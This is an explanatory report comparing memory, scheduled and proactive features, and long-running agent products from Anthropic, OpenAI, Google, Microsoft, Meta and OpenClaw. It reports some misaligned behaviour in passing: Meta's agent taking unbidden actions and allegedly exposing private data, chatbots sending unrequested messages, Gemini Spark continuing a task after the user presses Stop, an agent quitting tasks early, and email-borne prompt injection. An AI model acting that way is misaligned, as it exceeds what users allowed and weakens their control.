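Anthropic sells separate memory tools to developers who build their own products on Claude. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes the simplest, which gives Claude a folder for notes. Claude checks the folder before it starts a task, and can create, change or delete files there as it works. To read a note, Claude names the file and the developer's software returns the text. In one of Anthropic's examples, a customer service agent reads in a file of guidelines that it should address customers by their first names. The developer stores the files and so controls when the memory is erased. For example, a company could wipe the folder every night so that its agent has no memory of the day before.

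Managed Agents is a service in which Anthropic runs the agents itself. *Claude Managed Agents*, an online guide, dates its memory feature to April 2026. Several agents can share one store of files, so a note from one agent's session can influence another agent. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* suggests that a company make its central store read-only and let agents write only to stores for individual users. The service logs which agent and session each note came from, and a developer can restore an earlier version. For organisations that use the ordinary Claude apps, audit logs don't record members' edits to memory.

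*Anthropic adds dreaming & multiagent tools for Claude* (Tarre, 2026) reported that Anthropic added a background process for these agents in early May 2026. Anthropic calls it *dreaming*, as OpenAI does, but gives the developer more control. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, the developer supplies a memory store and between 1 and 100 transcripts of past sessions, and may add an instruction, such as to focus on coding style. Over minutes or hours, a Claude model reads them and writes a new store, merging duplicates, replacing outdated entries with the latest value and adding patterns it has found across the sessions. The original store is unchanged, so the developer can compare the two and discard the new one. The developer can also skip the review and let dreaming update the memory automatically.

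Anthropic presents the result as "self-improving agents". A dream produces only text files, so any improvement comes from better notes, and the model's weights stay the same. The evidence for improvement is thin. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that completion rates at the legal AI firm Harvey rose about sixfold with dreaming in the firm's own tests. That means the agents had been finishing at most about one task in six, which suggests that Harvey chose hard tasks or that the agents kept failing on something a note could fix. Harvey's agents learned workarounds for particular file types, which fits the second explanation.

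### The six questions applied

| Question | Search, August 2025 | Daily summary, September 2025 | Topic files, November 2026 | Managed Agents with dreaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What crosses the boundary? | Passages from old chats | A summary, plus search | Topic files shared with Cowork in the cloud, plus search on paid plans | Files in a memory store |
| Who writes it? | Nobody, as Claude reads the transcripts | A background process and the user | Claude during the chat, and the user | Agents, dreams and the developer |
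| When does the system read it? | When the user asks | At the start of each chat outside a project | At the start of a chat or task, and during it | During a session with the store attached |
| Can the system act unprompted? | No | No | Through scheduled Cowork tasks and Duet | If the developer sets it up that way |
| Do the weights change? | Not in use | Not in use | Not in use | Not in use |
| What reset remains? | Any new chat | Incognito chat, deleting the source chat, full reset | Incognito chat, deleting each topic, full reset | An earlier version, or a session with no store |

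## Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI, and how the five memory designs compare

OpenAI and Anthropic had to learn about a new user from her chats, or from accounts she chose to connect. Google, Microsoft and Meta often held years of data about her before she opened their assistants. Depending on the company, this data might include her emails, work documents, searches, or the videos she watched. These companies' assistants could therefore give a personal answer in the first chat.

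### Gemini's recall of past chats

Gemini's memory began with a list that users controlled. They could type entries in the settings or ask Gemini to remember something during a chat. Google's help page *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* includes examples such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes" and a reminder that the user doesn't own a car.

On 13 February 2025, Google also let Gemini draw on old conversations for subscribers to Gemini Advanced, then its paid plan. Citron (2025), in *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced*, explained that users could ask for a summary of an earlier chat or return to a question they had discussed before, and Gemini would use information from the relevant chats.

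The next version, announced in August 2025, also learned users' preferences. In one example from Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*, a user who has discussed a comic book asks for a birthday party theme that is "unique to me", without mentioning the old chat, and Gemini suggests her favourite character.

This setting was on by default. 9to5Google (2025) reported that free and paying users in selected countries would get it first, with the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland to follow. For users covered by EU or UK data protection law, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists consent as the legal basis for Memory. Consent under that law requires an active choice, so leaving a default-on setting unchanged would not count as consent.

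By default, Google deletes a user's Gemini activity after 18 months, but the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion. Google says that deleting a chat stops Gemini from using it for personalisation, so under the default setting Gemini should also stop using information from a chat after 18 months.

### Personal Intelligence

On 14 January 2026 Google introduced Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini combine information from Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search. It launched in beta for paying subscribers in the United States. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) describes how Woodward, who runs the Gemini app, used it at a tyre shop. He asked for his minivan's tyre size, and Gemini also suggested all-weather tyres, referring to family road trips it had found in Photos. When he needed his plate number at the counter, Gemini read it from a picture.

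He had not told Gemini about the trips or the number plate in an earlier chat. A system able to search his photos could have given the same help without any memory of past chats.

The connections are off by default, and users choose which apps to connect. According to a help page from March 2026, the Workspace connection includes Calendar and Drive as well as Gmail, and the Search connection includes Maps and Shopping. For Photos, Google required users to turn on face grouping and identify their own face. Gemini could then draw conclusions about a user's relationships as well as habits.

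Google says it does not train Gemini directly on a user's Gmail inbox or Photos library. Woodward writes that Google trains on "limited info", such as prompts and responses, after filtering or obscuring personal data. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's technical paper, also lists the summaries, excerpts and inferences that Gemini used to answer a prompt. An excerpt from an email could therefore enter the training data once Gemini has retrieved it, even though the inbox as a whole does not.

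### How Gemini selects what to read

Gemini 3 has a context window of 1 million tokens, or word fragments. A user's emails and photos often exceed that by orders of magnitude, so the software has to select which ones to include. Google calls this the context packing problem.

Suppose a user asks for restaurants near her hotel on her next trip. The system first checks whether the request is personal, because it can answer general questions faster without personal data. The model then searches her recent emails for the hotel booking and arrival time, and looks for past restaurant reservations to learn what she likes. It can also use her photos, past Gemini chats, and search and YouTube history.

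Some of this relies on *dense retrieval*, in which software converts each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. It can then match "somewhere to eat" with a booking confirmation that shares none of those words. The system selects and condenses the useful pieces and places them in the context window, where the model uses them to write its answer.

Venkatachary does not explain how the system ranks competing items or how much room it gives each source. The paper also contains no test results, so outsiders can't tell how often the selection goes wrong.

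Searching an inbox also makes prompt injection possible, because anyone who knows a user's address can send an email that a later search may retrieve. Deleting the user's chats would not remove the email. Google says it has made the system more resistant to such attacks, but gives no figures.

### The errors Google admits

In the paper, Google is unusually open about the kinds of mistakes Gemini makes. One is using a true fact where it doesn't belong, which it calls "tunnel vision". A user who likes coffee shops may get an itinerary for Australia built around them, and someone with a marathon coming up who asks about socks may see only running socks. Willison ran into the same problem when ChatGPT put his home town into a picture of a dog.

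Gemini can also mistake another person's interests for the user's. If a user buys heavy metal concert tickets for her brother, Gemini may see the receipt and recommend similar concerts to her. Woodward gives the example of a father who has hundreds of photos from golf courses but goes there only because his son plays. Such errors are especially likely when an assistant reads data from other products. A receipt shows who paid but not whom the purchase was for, which a user could explain in a chat, and a whole household may share one YouTube account.

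Other mistakes involve time. Gemini may place a future application deadline in the past, or suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner. It often treats purchases and bookings as final, so it may recommend the sequel to a book the user returned the next day. OpenAI's Singapore example involved the same problem, and Venkatachary acknowledges that Gemini can miss a cancellation.

Corrections don't always work either. A user may tell Gemini that she doesn't usually eat steak and still get a steakhouse recommendation a week later. Google says this happens more often with ambiguous prompts. The design may contribute, because her old restaurant bookings stay in Gmail, and the system has to find the correction and give it more weight than the bookings.

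### Search, Chrome and voice

On 17 March 2026 Google extended Personal Intelligence to everyone in the United States who used AI Mode, the chatbot inside Google Search. Google's *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people* (2026) also announced a gradual release to free users of the Gemini app and of Gemini in Chrome, the assistant built into the browser. Google excluded work and school accounts.

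Gemini Live, the spoken version of the assistant, followed in June. Li (2026), in *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info*, found that Live could refer to earlier text conversations, although a settings page still listed the feature as "coming soon". Gemini also remembers details from a Live conversation in later chats, according to Android Authority's *Gemini Live just got more personal with a memory upgrade* (2026). Thurrott reported that Google began releasing Personal Intelligence to Live users worldwide on 26 August.

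In 2026 Google added a way to import memories from other assistants, so users who switch to Gemini don't have to start over. As Google's *Make the switch* explains, Gemini supplies a prompt that the user pastes into her old assistant, which summarises her preferences. She pastes the summary into Gemini, which saves it for later chats. She can also upload her full chat history as a ZIP file, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*.

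### What Gemini users can see and delete

In November 2026 Google began releasing a Memory summary page, where users can read, correct and delete what Gemini has learned. Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini now lets you see everything it remembers about you* describes bullet points about the user's background, relationships, work and interests. Free Press Journal's *Gemini Gets 'Memory Summary' Page* adds that a history view shows past changes.

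Google officially limited the page to adults in the United States with a paid plan, but Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* that it worked on a free account outside the country.

Ellis (2026) writes in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* that users can check "exactly what Gemini knows" in one window. That is probably too strong for users who have connected other apps, because Gemini can search an inbox to answer a question, and a short summary can't list every email it might find. Google's technical paper also warns that users who ask for their personal information may not see all of it.

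To remove a fact that Gemini got from a connected app, the user needs to delete every chat containing the fact and disconnect the app, according to Google's March 2026 help page. If the user does only one of these, Gemini may still find the fact in an old chat or in the app. Deleting the original email or photo also helps, but Gemini may take days to reflect the change.

Connected apps can also carry information between sessions when chat memory is off. Suppose a user asks Gemini to put a dentist's appointment in her calendar, then deletes the chat. The appointment stays, because deleting Gemini activity doesn't delete data in other Google services. Gemini can then read the appointment in a new chat if it has access to the calendar. Zhu and Cai call this environmental persistence.

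Gemini users can avoid personalisation in a single conversation in two ways. They can turn off Personal Intelligence for that chat, which stops Gemini from using past chats, standing instructions and connected apps in it, though Google warns that later chats may still draw on that conversation. They can also use a temporary chat, which Google doesn't use to personalise later chats or train its models. Google keeps a temporary chat for 72 hours and uses up to the last 24 hours of it as context.

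### Microsoft Copilot

Microsoft sells two assistants under the name Copilot. One is a consumer app, and the other, Microsoft 365 Copilot, works with an organisation's email, documents and meetings.

Microsoft announced memory for the consumer Copilot app on 4 April 2025. With the user's permission, Copilot would remember details from conversations, such as a dog's name or a difficult project at work. Users could manage these memories in a dashboard or opt out of the feature. In October 2025 Microsoft added connectors, which let Copilot search accounts that the user chooses to link, including Outlook, OneDrive, Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar.

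Microsoft 365 Copilot could use work data before it had chat memory. When an employee asks about a project, the software searches the emails, files and meetings she has permission to see and adds relevant passages to the context window. If Copilot helped her draft a plan on Monday and she saved it, a new session on Thursday could retrieve the plan but not her rejection of two earlier versions, which was recorded only in the chat.

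In July 2025 Microsoft added memory to this product too. Copilot could save facts and preferences from conversations, such as a liking for short answers in bullet points. The feature was on by default, but employees could turn it off for themselves and administrators could turn it off for the whole organisation.

### Meta AI

Meta announced on 27 January 2025 that Meta AI could remember details from one-to-one chats on Facebook, Messenger and WhatsApp in the United States and Canada. Users could ask it to remember something, or it could pick up a detail by itself. In Meta's example, a user who is offered a breakfast idea with eggs replies that she is vegan, and Meta AI can take this into account the next time she asks for a recipe. It did not save memories from group chats, and users could delete what it had saved.

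The same announcement described answers based on data from Meta's social networks. If a user asked for a weekend activity for her family, Meta AI could use the home location on her Facebook profile and the short videos she had recently watched. When Meta released a separate Meta AI app in April 2025, it said the assistant would draw on users' profiles and the content they liked or engaged with. The assistant could combine Facebook and Instagram data for people who had linked the two accounts.

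What a user watches is weaker evidence of their preferences than what they tell an assistant. A user may watch a country music clip because a friend sent it, and the viewing record alone won't show that. Google's golf example illustrates a similar risk, but Google asks users to connect their apps first, whereas Meta presented this personalisation as an ordinary part of the assistant. Since December 2025, Meta has also used chats with its assistant to choose posts and advertisements.

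### The five designs side by side

The entries for Copilot and Meta AI come from company announcements in 2025, so their settings may have changed since.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Copilot | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the memory? | Mainly a background process; the user can correct it (June 2026) | Claude during a chat, and the user (July 2026) | Gemini, from past chats; the user can add instructions and edits (October 2026) | Copilot, from chats; the user can manage it (April 2025) | Meta AI, asked or unasked (January 2025) |
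| Sources | Chats; files and Gmail on some plans (May 2026) | Chats and Cowork in the cloud (August 2026) | Chats (August 2025); connected Google apps (January 2026) | Chats (April 2025); linked accounts (October 2025); work data in Microsoft 365 (July 2025) | One-to-one chats (January 2025); Facebook and Instagram data (April 2025) |
| Default | On for most users (June 2025) | On for individuals (August 2026); varies for organisations (November 2026) | Chats on (August 2025); apps off (January 2026) | Consumer app: with permission (April 2025); Microsoft 365: on (July 2025) | On in the US and Canada (April 2025) |
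| Can the user see all of it? | No, the summary may omit details (June 2026) | Yes for saved notes, according to Anthropic (August 2026) | A summary for eligible users (November 2026) | A dashboard of memories (April 2025) | Saved memories only (January 2025) |
| Separation between projects | Optional (August 2026) | Partial by default, full if chosen (November 2026) | None announced for chat memory (August 2025) | None announced (April 2025) | None announced, but group chats left out (January 2025) |
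| Available reset | Temporary chat; deletion from every source (October 2026) | Incognito chat; full reset (November 2026) | Temporary chat (October 2026); deleting chats and disconnecting apps (March 2026) | Deleting memories or opting out (April 2025) | Deleting memories (January 2025) |

A source links one session to another if it contains something from an earlier session, as old chats and notes based on them do. An airline's flight confirmation and a record of videos watched on Instagram contain nothing from earlier sessions. Giving an assistant access to that kind of data can be a serious privacy decision, but it doesn't by itself link sessions. Sessions become linked when the assistant can also write to the same place, as with the dentist's appointment.

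It also matters who writes the memory, because the model can't choose what text to pass on to later sessions if only the user can add to the list. In all five products, the system now chooses at least some of that text. These settings don't show whether training rewards it for planning ahead.

Separate projects and temporary chats restore part of the old boundary between sessions. Google deletes its copy of a temporary chat after 72 hours, while Anthropic keeps an incognito chat for at least 30 days, but both preserve the boundary as long as no later session can read the chat. The difference in retention time may matter a great deal to someone discussing a medical problem.

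Many people never open the settings, so the defaults affect how many people use a memory feature, though not what it can do. Letting users see what the system has stored about them matters mostly for privacy and accuracy. A wrong note affects the next chat either way, but users can correct or delete it only if they know it exists.

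## Assistants that act between sessions

Memory lets an old chat influence a new one, but the user still has to open the new one. In 2025 and 2026 the same companies released proactive features, which start work while no chat is open. Some run when the user has told them to. Others follow a schedule the company chose, or let the model decide whether anything is worth doing.

### Tasks the user schedules

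OpenAI launched scheduled tasks in January 2025 as a beta for ChatGPT's Plus, Pro and Team plans. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI launches Scheduled Tasks in ChatGPT* listed reminders, daily briefings and language practice as typical uses. A user could ask for five Italian words every morning, and ChatGPT would write them each day without another request.

In June 2026 OpenAI relaunched the feature with a page that shows each task and its next run. According to IT Brief New Zealand, it also added monitoring tasks, which notify the user only when there is something to report. In an example from OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a user writes "Let me know when my package is delivered", and ChatGPT sets up an hourly check of Gmail. Each check can use information from earlier ones, and the task can end by itself once the package has arrived.

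By November 2026, free users could run a task once a day, and subscribers to most paid plans could run one every hour. On Plus and higher plans, a new email, a Slack message or activity on the code-sharing site GitHub could also start a task. Each user's event-triggered tasks could run up to 720 times a day in total. The limit on active tasks ranged from 3 on the free plan to 15 on Pro.

A task can read connected apps and act in them within the permissions the user has granted. OpenAI says ChatGPT "may" need approval before it sends a message or changes outside data, so users can't assume it will always ask. When approval is needed, the task pauses until the user has reviewed the action.

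A task continues after the user closes its chat. The user can stop it by pausing or deleting it on the Scheduled page, and deleting the chat also pauses it. Tasks count towards a plan's usage limits even when they post nothing, because the model still runs in the background.

OpenAI schedules some of the tasks on the page itself. For example, connecting a bank account to ChatGPT's finance feature may create a "Weekly finances update" that the user didn't ask for. The user can delete it like any other task.

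Google added scheduled actions to Gemini in June 2025, with a limit of 10 active at a time, as 9to5Google reported. Gemini turns on each new action automatically and shows a card with a pause button. If an action depends on location, Gemini keeps using the place where the user was when they created the action, so a morning weather report set up in Leeds will still cover Leeds after the user flies to Rome.

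Google's newer agent, Gemini Spark, has its own schedules, up to 50 at once. They can start at a set time, when a matching email arrives, or when there is news on a chosen topic. In one example from Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark*, Spark drafts a reply whenever the user's manager emails a request. Between July and October 2026, Google extended Spark to Canada, India, Japan and several other countries.

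Gemini Spark can use connected apps, past chats, the user's location and websites the user has signed in to. Google designed it to ask before it sends messages, changes data, buys anything or submits a web form. But Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* warns that users may be unable to stop an unintended action if a schedule runs while they are offline.

If the user presses Stop in Chrome's side panel, Spark stops browsing there, but it may continue the task in a remote browser or with another tool. To cancel the whole task, the user has to press Stop in Spark's own text box. The remote browser also saves sign-in details for later sessions, an example of what Zhu and Cai call authority persistence. Turning Spark off deletes those details and pauses all schedules, which resume automatically if the user turns it back on.

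### A briefing written overnight

ChatGPT Pulse, which OpenAI released to Pro subscribers on mobile on 25 September 2025, chose its own subjects, whereas the user normally specifies what a scheduled task should do. OpenAI announced it in *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) with the line "Now ChatGPT can start the conversation". ChatGPT researched the subjects overnight and presented the results each morning as illustrated cards, five to ten a day according to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Feature Offers Users a Personalized Daily Briefing* (2025).

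Pulse worked only with memory switched on. It drew on current news and on the user's memories, past chats and feedback on earlier cards. Users could also let it read their Gmail and Google Calendar in the background, but this access was off by default. It could draft an agenda for a meeting in the calendar, but OpenAI described no way for it to send or buy anything.

One day's cards affected the next day's. In a hypothetical example, a user has asked ChatGPT about her balcony garden and mentioned that she loves tomatoes, and her connected calendar shows a trip to London.

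On Monday night ChatGPT reads all this and prepares Tuesday's cards, including one on tomato varieties for small spaces, one on London restaurants and one on hiking trails. On Tuesday morning she opens the tomato card and asks how large the pots should be, which adds the exchange to her chat history. She gives the restaurant card a thumbs down and writes that she will be eating with family. She ignores the hiking card, and ChatGPT deletes it after a day.

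Pulse then asks what she prefers when she travels and says her answer will shape tomorrow's cards. She picks "One-of-a-kind experiences", one of the options in OpenAI's launch screenshots. At the end of the briefing, Pulse lists possible topics for Wednesday and invites other suggestions. She asks for free local events at the weekend. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse*, the next morning's briefing would usually include requests made before 10pm.

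On Tuesday night, ChatGPT can also draw on the chat about pots, her comment on the restaurants, her travel preference and her request. Wednesday's cards might cover planting dates, an unusual tour of London and a free concert, but not restaurants.

The chat about pots now counts as evidence that she is interested in tomatoes, although she had it only because ChatGPT raised the subject. OpenAI didn't explain whether Pulse gave less weight to chats it had prompted than to chats that users started themselves. If it gave them equal weight, a topic could keep returning partly because Pulse had introduced it. She could delete the chat and her feedback history, but she would first have to notice the pattern.

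Pulse did not change the model's weights overnight. As with other chats, OpenAI could later train on Pulse conversations in a user's history if the user's settings allowed it, but it excluded content from Gmail and Calendar.

To stop Pulse, users had to turn off a setting called "Reference memories in Suggestions". Another switch removed Pulse from the main chat window but left it running.

### OpenAI returns to the timer

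OpenAI had planned to offer Pulse to Plus subscribers and eventually to everyone. In June 2026, when only Pro users had it, the company announced that it would retire the feature within 14 days. It said that proactive features were most useful when users could steer them, and that scheduled tasks had proved popular after it added them to Pulse. Many of the college students who tested Pulse before its launch had similarly said that they found it useful only after they told it what they wanted to see.

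OpenAI advised Pulse users to schedule a daily briefing based on their past chats and emails. ChatGPT still chooses the subjects, but users now request the briefing themselves and can delete it from their task list.

Google was expanding a similar feature at the time. It introduced Daily Brief in May 2026 for paying subscribers in the United States and made it free there on 8 September, as Droid Life's *Google Makes Gemini’s Daily Brief a Free Feature* (2026) reported. Each morning, Gemini uses the user's email, calendar and past chats to write a brief that lists urgent items and suggests steps towards longer-term goals. At launch, users couldn't choose when the brief arrived, according to Google's *Daily Brief*.

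Users can mark an item in the brief as complete, dismiss it, rate it or start a chat about it, and Google uses all of these actions to personalise later briefs. They can also check where each item came from. The brief is on by default for eligible users, who must have turned on Memory and connected Google Workspace. They can turn off the brief separately in the settings.

### Messages nobody asked for

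A chatbot can also restart a conversation that the user has left. Business Insider, citing leaked documents, reported in July 2025 that Meta was training chatbots to do this on Messenger, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025), the project, known as Omni, aimed to bring users back. It involved characters that people create in Meta's AI Studio. These characters can have their own personalities and remember details about users.

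BusinessGhana's *Meta has found another way to keep you engaged* reports that Meta confirmed the test to TechCrunch. In a sample message, a character called "The Maestro of Movie Magic" offers recommendations for the user's next film night. Characters could refer to past conversations in these messages and send them without the user's prior approval.

Meta allowed these messages only if the user had started the conversation and sent the character at least five messages within 14 days. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* adds that the character would not write again if the user ignored the first follow-up. Instagram already let people mute an AI's future messages in 2024.

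These rules determine when a character may write, but the reports don't specify whether the model chooses the moment within that period or ordinary software sends the message after a fixed delay. The reports describe a test, so they don't establish whether Meta's characters still send follow-ups.

In January 2026, after reports of problematic chats with minors, Meta announced that it would block teenagers worldwide from using its AI characters until it had a revised version (The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors*). As of June 2026, teenagers could still use only the main assistant, according to a Meta help page.

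A system may also act unprompted when its developer did not intend it to. In November 2026 Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described "unbidden actions" by Muse, Meta's new agent. Employees worried that Muse was mixing up conversations from different accounts and exposing private data. Days later, Montana's attorney general was leading a multi-state investigation into reports that Muse had profiled users and exposed data such as bank balances, according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026). These are concerns and allegations, and the cause may be an ordinary fault in how Meta separates accounts. They have little bearing on whether the 2025 follow-up messages were safe.

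### An agent that wakes every half hour

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people run on their own computers and can message through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Its heartbeat function wakes the model at regular intervals to check whether anything needs attention. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* gives the default interval as 30 minutes (48 runs a day), or an hour for users who log in through an Anthropic account.

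At each interval, the software sends the model a standard prompt to read a checklist file called HEARTBEAT.md, if there is one, and follow it strictly. One of OpenClaw's sample checklists includes looking for urgent emails and, during the day, checking in with the user if nothing else is pending. The user can give each item its own interval, such as every two hours for the calendar. If nothing needs attention, the model replies with a fixed code, which the software removes so that the user isn't disturbed.

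By default the heartbeat runs in the agent's main session, so the model also receives the earlier conversation. OpenClaw estimates that this uses roughly 100,000 tokens per run, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 if the user sets each heartbeat to run in a fresh session. Using fresh sessions mainly saves money, but it also restores some of the old boundary between sessions.

The software skips the run if the checklist is empty, but if the file is missing, the run goes ahead and, in OpenClaw's words, "the model decides what to do". The standard prompt limits this by telling the model not to infer or repeat old tasks from earlier chats. An earlier version of the prompt encouraged it to consider outstanding tasks and to check on "your human" now and then.

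A heartbeat is a full agent turn, and OpenClaw's guide describes no separate approval step. By default, OpenClaw doesn't send the result to WhatsApp or other outside channels, so the user may not learn what the agent did unless she checks. She can limit heartbeats to certain hours or turn them off by setting the interval to zero. By default, each run times out after at most ten minutes.

Nous Research makes a comparable agent that leaves fewer decisions to the model. In *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, the user sets the interval and the job, such as checking every 15 minutes whether a software test has finished. The prompt also includes an instruction to stop if nothing meaningful has changed, so that the agent doesn't invent work.

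### Who decides to act

All these features do something while the user is away, but they leave different decisions to the model.

| Feature | Who sets the trigger? | Who chooses the subject? | Who decides whether to contact the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT task at a fixed time | The user | The user | The user, in advance |
| ChatGPT monitoring task | The user | The user | The model, if it finds a relevant change |
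| Weekly finances update | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, in advance |
| Pulse, until mid-2026 | OpenAI | The model, guided by feedback | OpenAI, once a day |
| Meta's follow-up test, 2025 | Meta | The chatbot, from past chats | Unclear |
| OpenClaw with a checklist | OpenClaw's default or the user | Mainly the user | The model, if outside delivery is on |
| OpenClaw without a checklist | OpenClaw's default or the user | The model | The model, if outside delivery is on |

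The user decides what an ordinary scheduled task does and when it runs. A monitoring task requires the model to use some judgement, but only about a question the user has asked. Pulse went further by choosing the subjects, although it ran once a night whether or not there was anything useful to report. Meta's chatbots sent people messages they hadn't requested, but it isn't known whether the model itself chose to send them.

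OpenClaw without a checklist is the clearest case of a system choosing to act. The clock starts each run, and the model decides whether to act and what to do. Users can give the agent more choice because the checklist is an ordinary file that it can edit. OpenClaw suggests adding a prompt line that tells the agent to replace the checklist when it becomes stale. The agent can then decide during one run what to work on in later ones.

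## Agent products that work for hours or days

An OpenClaw heartbeat ends within minutes by default, but during 2025 and 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic made runs of many hours an ordinary use of their programming tools. In July 2026 an engineer described keeping dozens of Claude instances working on a single 11-day project.

### From supervised steps to day-long runs

The early agents needed a person nearby. Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025, clicked and typed in a web browser and gave control back to the user for logins and payments. Claude Code followed a month later and by default asked permission before it changed a file or ran a command. In May OpenAI released Codex, a cloud programming agent that typically took 1 to 30 minutes per task. ChatGPT agent, released in July, combined Operator's browser with OpenAI's research tool on one virtual computer. It could do longer tasks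 by itself but still asked permission before steps such as a purchase.

Within months the companies were claiming much longer runs. In September 2025 Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had worked on complex tasks for more than 30 hours. On 19 November OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and reported that it had run for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations. The Decoder noted that OpenAI gave no details of the work, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time was useful.

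OpenAI's figure is for programming, which suits long runs because an agent can test its own work. OpenAI says the model keeps revising its code and fixing test failures until it succeeds. A ChatGPT or Cowork agent planning a holiday has no comparable way to test whether the user will like the hotel.

Heavy use of agents can come from parallel runs rather than long ones. A report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives OpenAI's figures for its own research staff. Agents now work 5.7 eight-hour "agent workdays" per researcher per day, up from 0.5. That is about 46 hours of work a day, which is possible only because researchers run several agents at once. By mid-October 2026, more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four.

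### How a run outlasts the context window

An agent that works all day reads and writes far more text than its context window can hold. OpenAI's solution is *compaction*. When the text of a run nears the limit, the system replaces it with a summary of what seems relevant, much as Claude does in a long chat. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card* (2025), the model was the first OpenAI trained to use compaction, and it can work through millions of tokens in one task.

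A summary can leave out a detail that the agent needs later. Suppose an agent spends the morning discovering that a software library breaks a web shop's payment page. If the summary records only that the page works, the agent may install the library again in the afternoon.

Anthropic has also used written handovers between fresh instances of Claude. Its *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares the problem to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift. ZhiKe AI's *How Effective Harnesses Keep Long‑Running AI Agents Productive* explains that an "initialization agent" runs once at the beginning. It writes a start-up script and a progress file, and saves a first version of the project in Git, a system that records changes to code. A coding agent then works on one feature at a time and leaves a record for the next instance.

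For the web shop, one instance might build the product page, test it, save the code and write in the progress file that the search box still shows duplicates. The next instance starts with an empty context window. It reads the file, runs the script to start the shop and fixes the search box.

Anthropic calls each of these shifts a session, but here the whole series counts as one session because the user gives one assignment and gets back one result. The progress file carries information from one shift to the next, as saved memories do between chats.

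Starting with an empty window also helped stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from finishing tasks too early. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the model tended to do this as it neared its context limit, a habit some developers call "context anxiety", and that Anthropic added resets to the harness to deal with it. Anthropic reconsidered the resets with Claude Opus 4.5 and now cites them as an example of a fix that developers should question again when a better model arrives.

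A later design from Anthropic divides the work between a planner, a generator that writes the code and an evaluator, so the agent that wrote the code isn't the only judge of it. InfoQ (2026) reports that runs went through 5 to 15 rounds of improvement and sometimes took up to four hours.

### Half a million lines of code in 11 days

Bun is a toolkit for running and building programs in JavaScript. In July 2026 its co-founder Jarred Sumner, who works at Anthropic, described using Claude to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. The port took 11 days and used about 50 workflows, which are automated loops that hand out work to many Claude instances. Sumner was the only engineer supervising them.

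The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes the port step by step. Sumner barred the Claude instances from running slow commands, including Rust's build tool. The work was still too slow, so he divided it into four parts, each with its own working copy of the code and 16 instances. The 64 instances translated everything in about two days, averaging roughly 8,400 lines each. Every change had to go through two reviews meant to find faults before it was saved.

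At that point none of the new code compiled. Claude went through it one unit at a time and fixed about 1,600 compiler errors in around 12 hours.

Sumner had not expected the experiment to work, according to his account as quoted by Willison (2026). He changed his mind after a few days, when a large share of Bun's tests were passing and he saw how closely the Rust code matched the original. The tests contain a million separate checks and don't depend on the language Bun is written in. That made them essential, since nobody could carefully read the million lines of new code.

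Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output for bugs. When he found a problem, he had Claude change the workflow that was producing it. No single instance had to work for all 11 days or keep the whole project in its context window.

Anthropic reports that individual developers there used Claude to move ten software packages to new languages in about a month, and that such projects took years until recently. Anthropic sells Claude and employs Sumner, so it has an interest in reporting good results. Translation also suits agents well because the old program already defines what the new one should do, whereas most new software doesn't start with a test suite of a million checks.

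### What METR's time horizon measures

The companies report how much time passed during a run. METR also states its time horizon in hours, but these are the hours a skilled person would need to do the task.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR gets those human times. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours long. Where it has no reliable attempts, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

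Each AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write it is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, and $\beta$ and $h$ are numbers chosen to fit the agent's results. A larger $\beta$ means that success falls off more steeply as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon.

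The 80% horizon, the point on the same curve where the chance of success is 80%, is much shorter than the 50% horizon. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, the 50% horizon is at least 16 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the model's 80% horizon at 4 hours.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, not how long the agent runs. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent four times as fast would finish a 12-hour task in three hours. An agent could also run for 24 hours on work that a person would finish in an afternoon.

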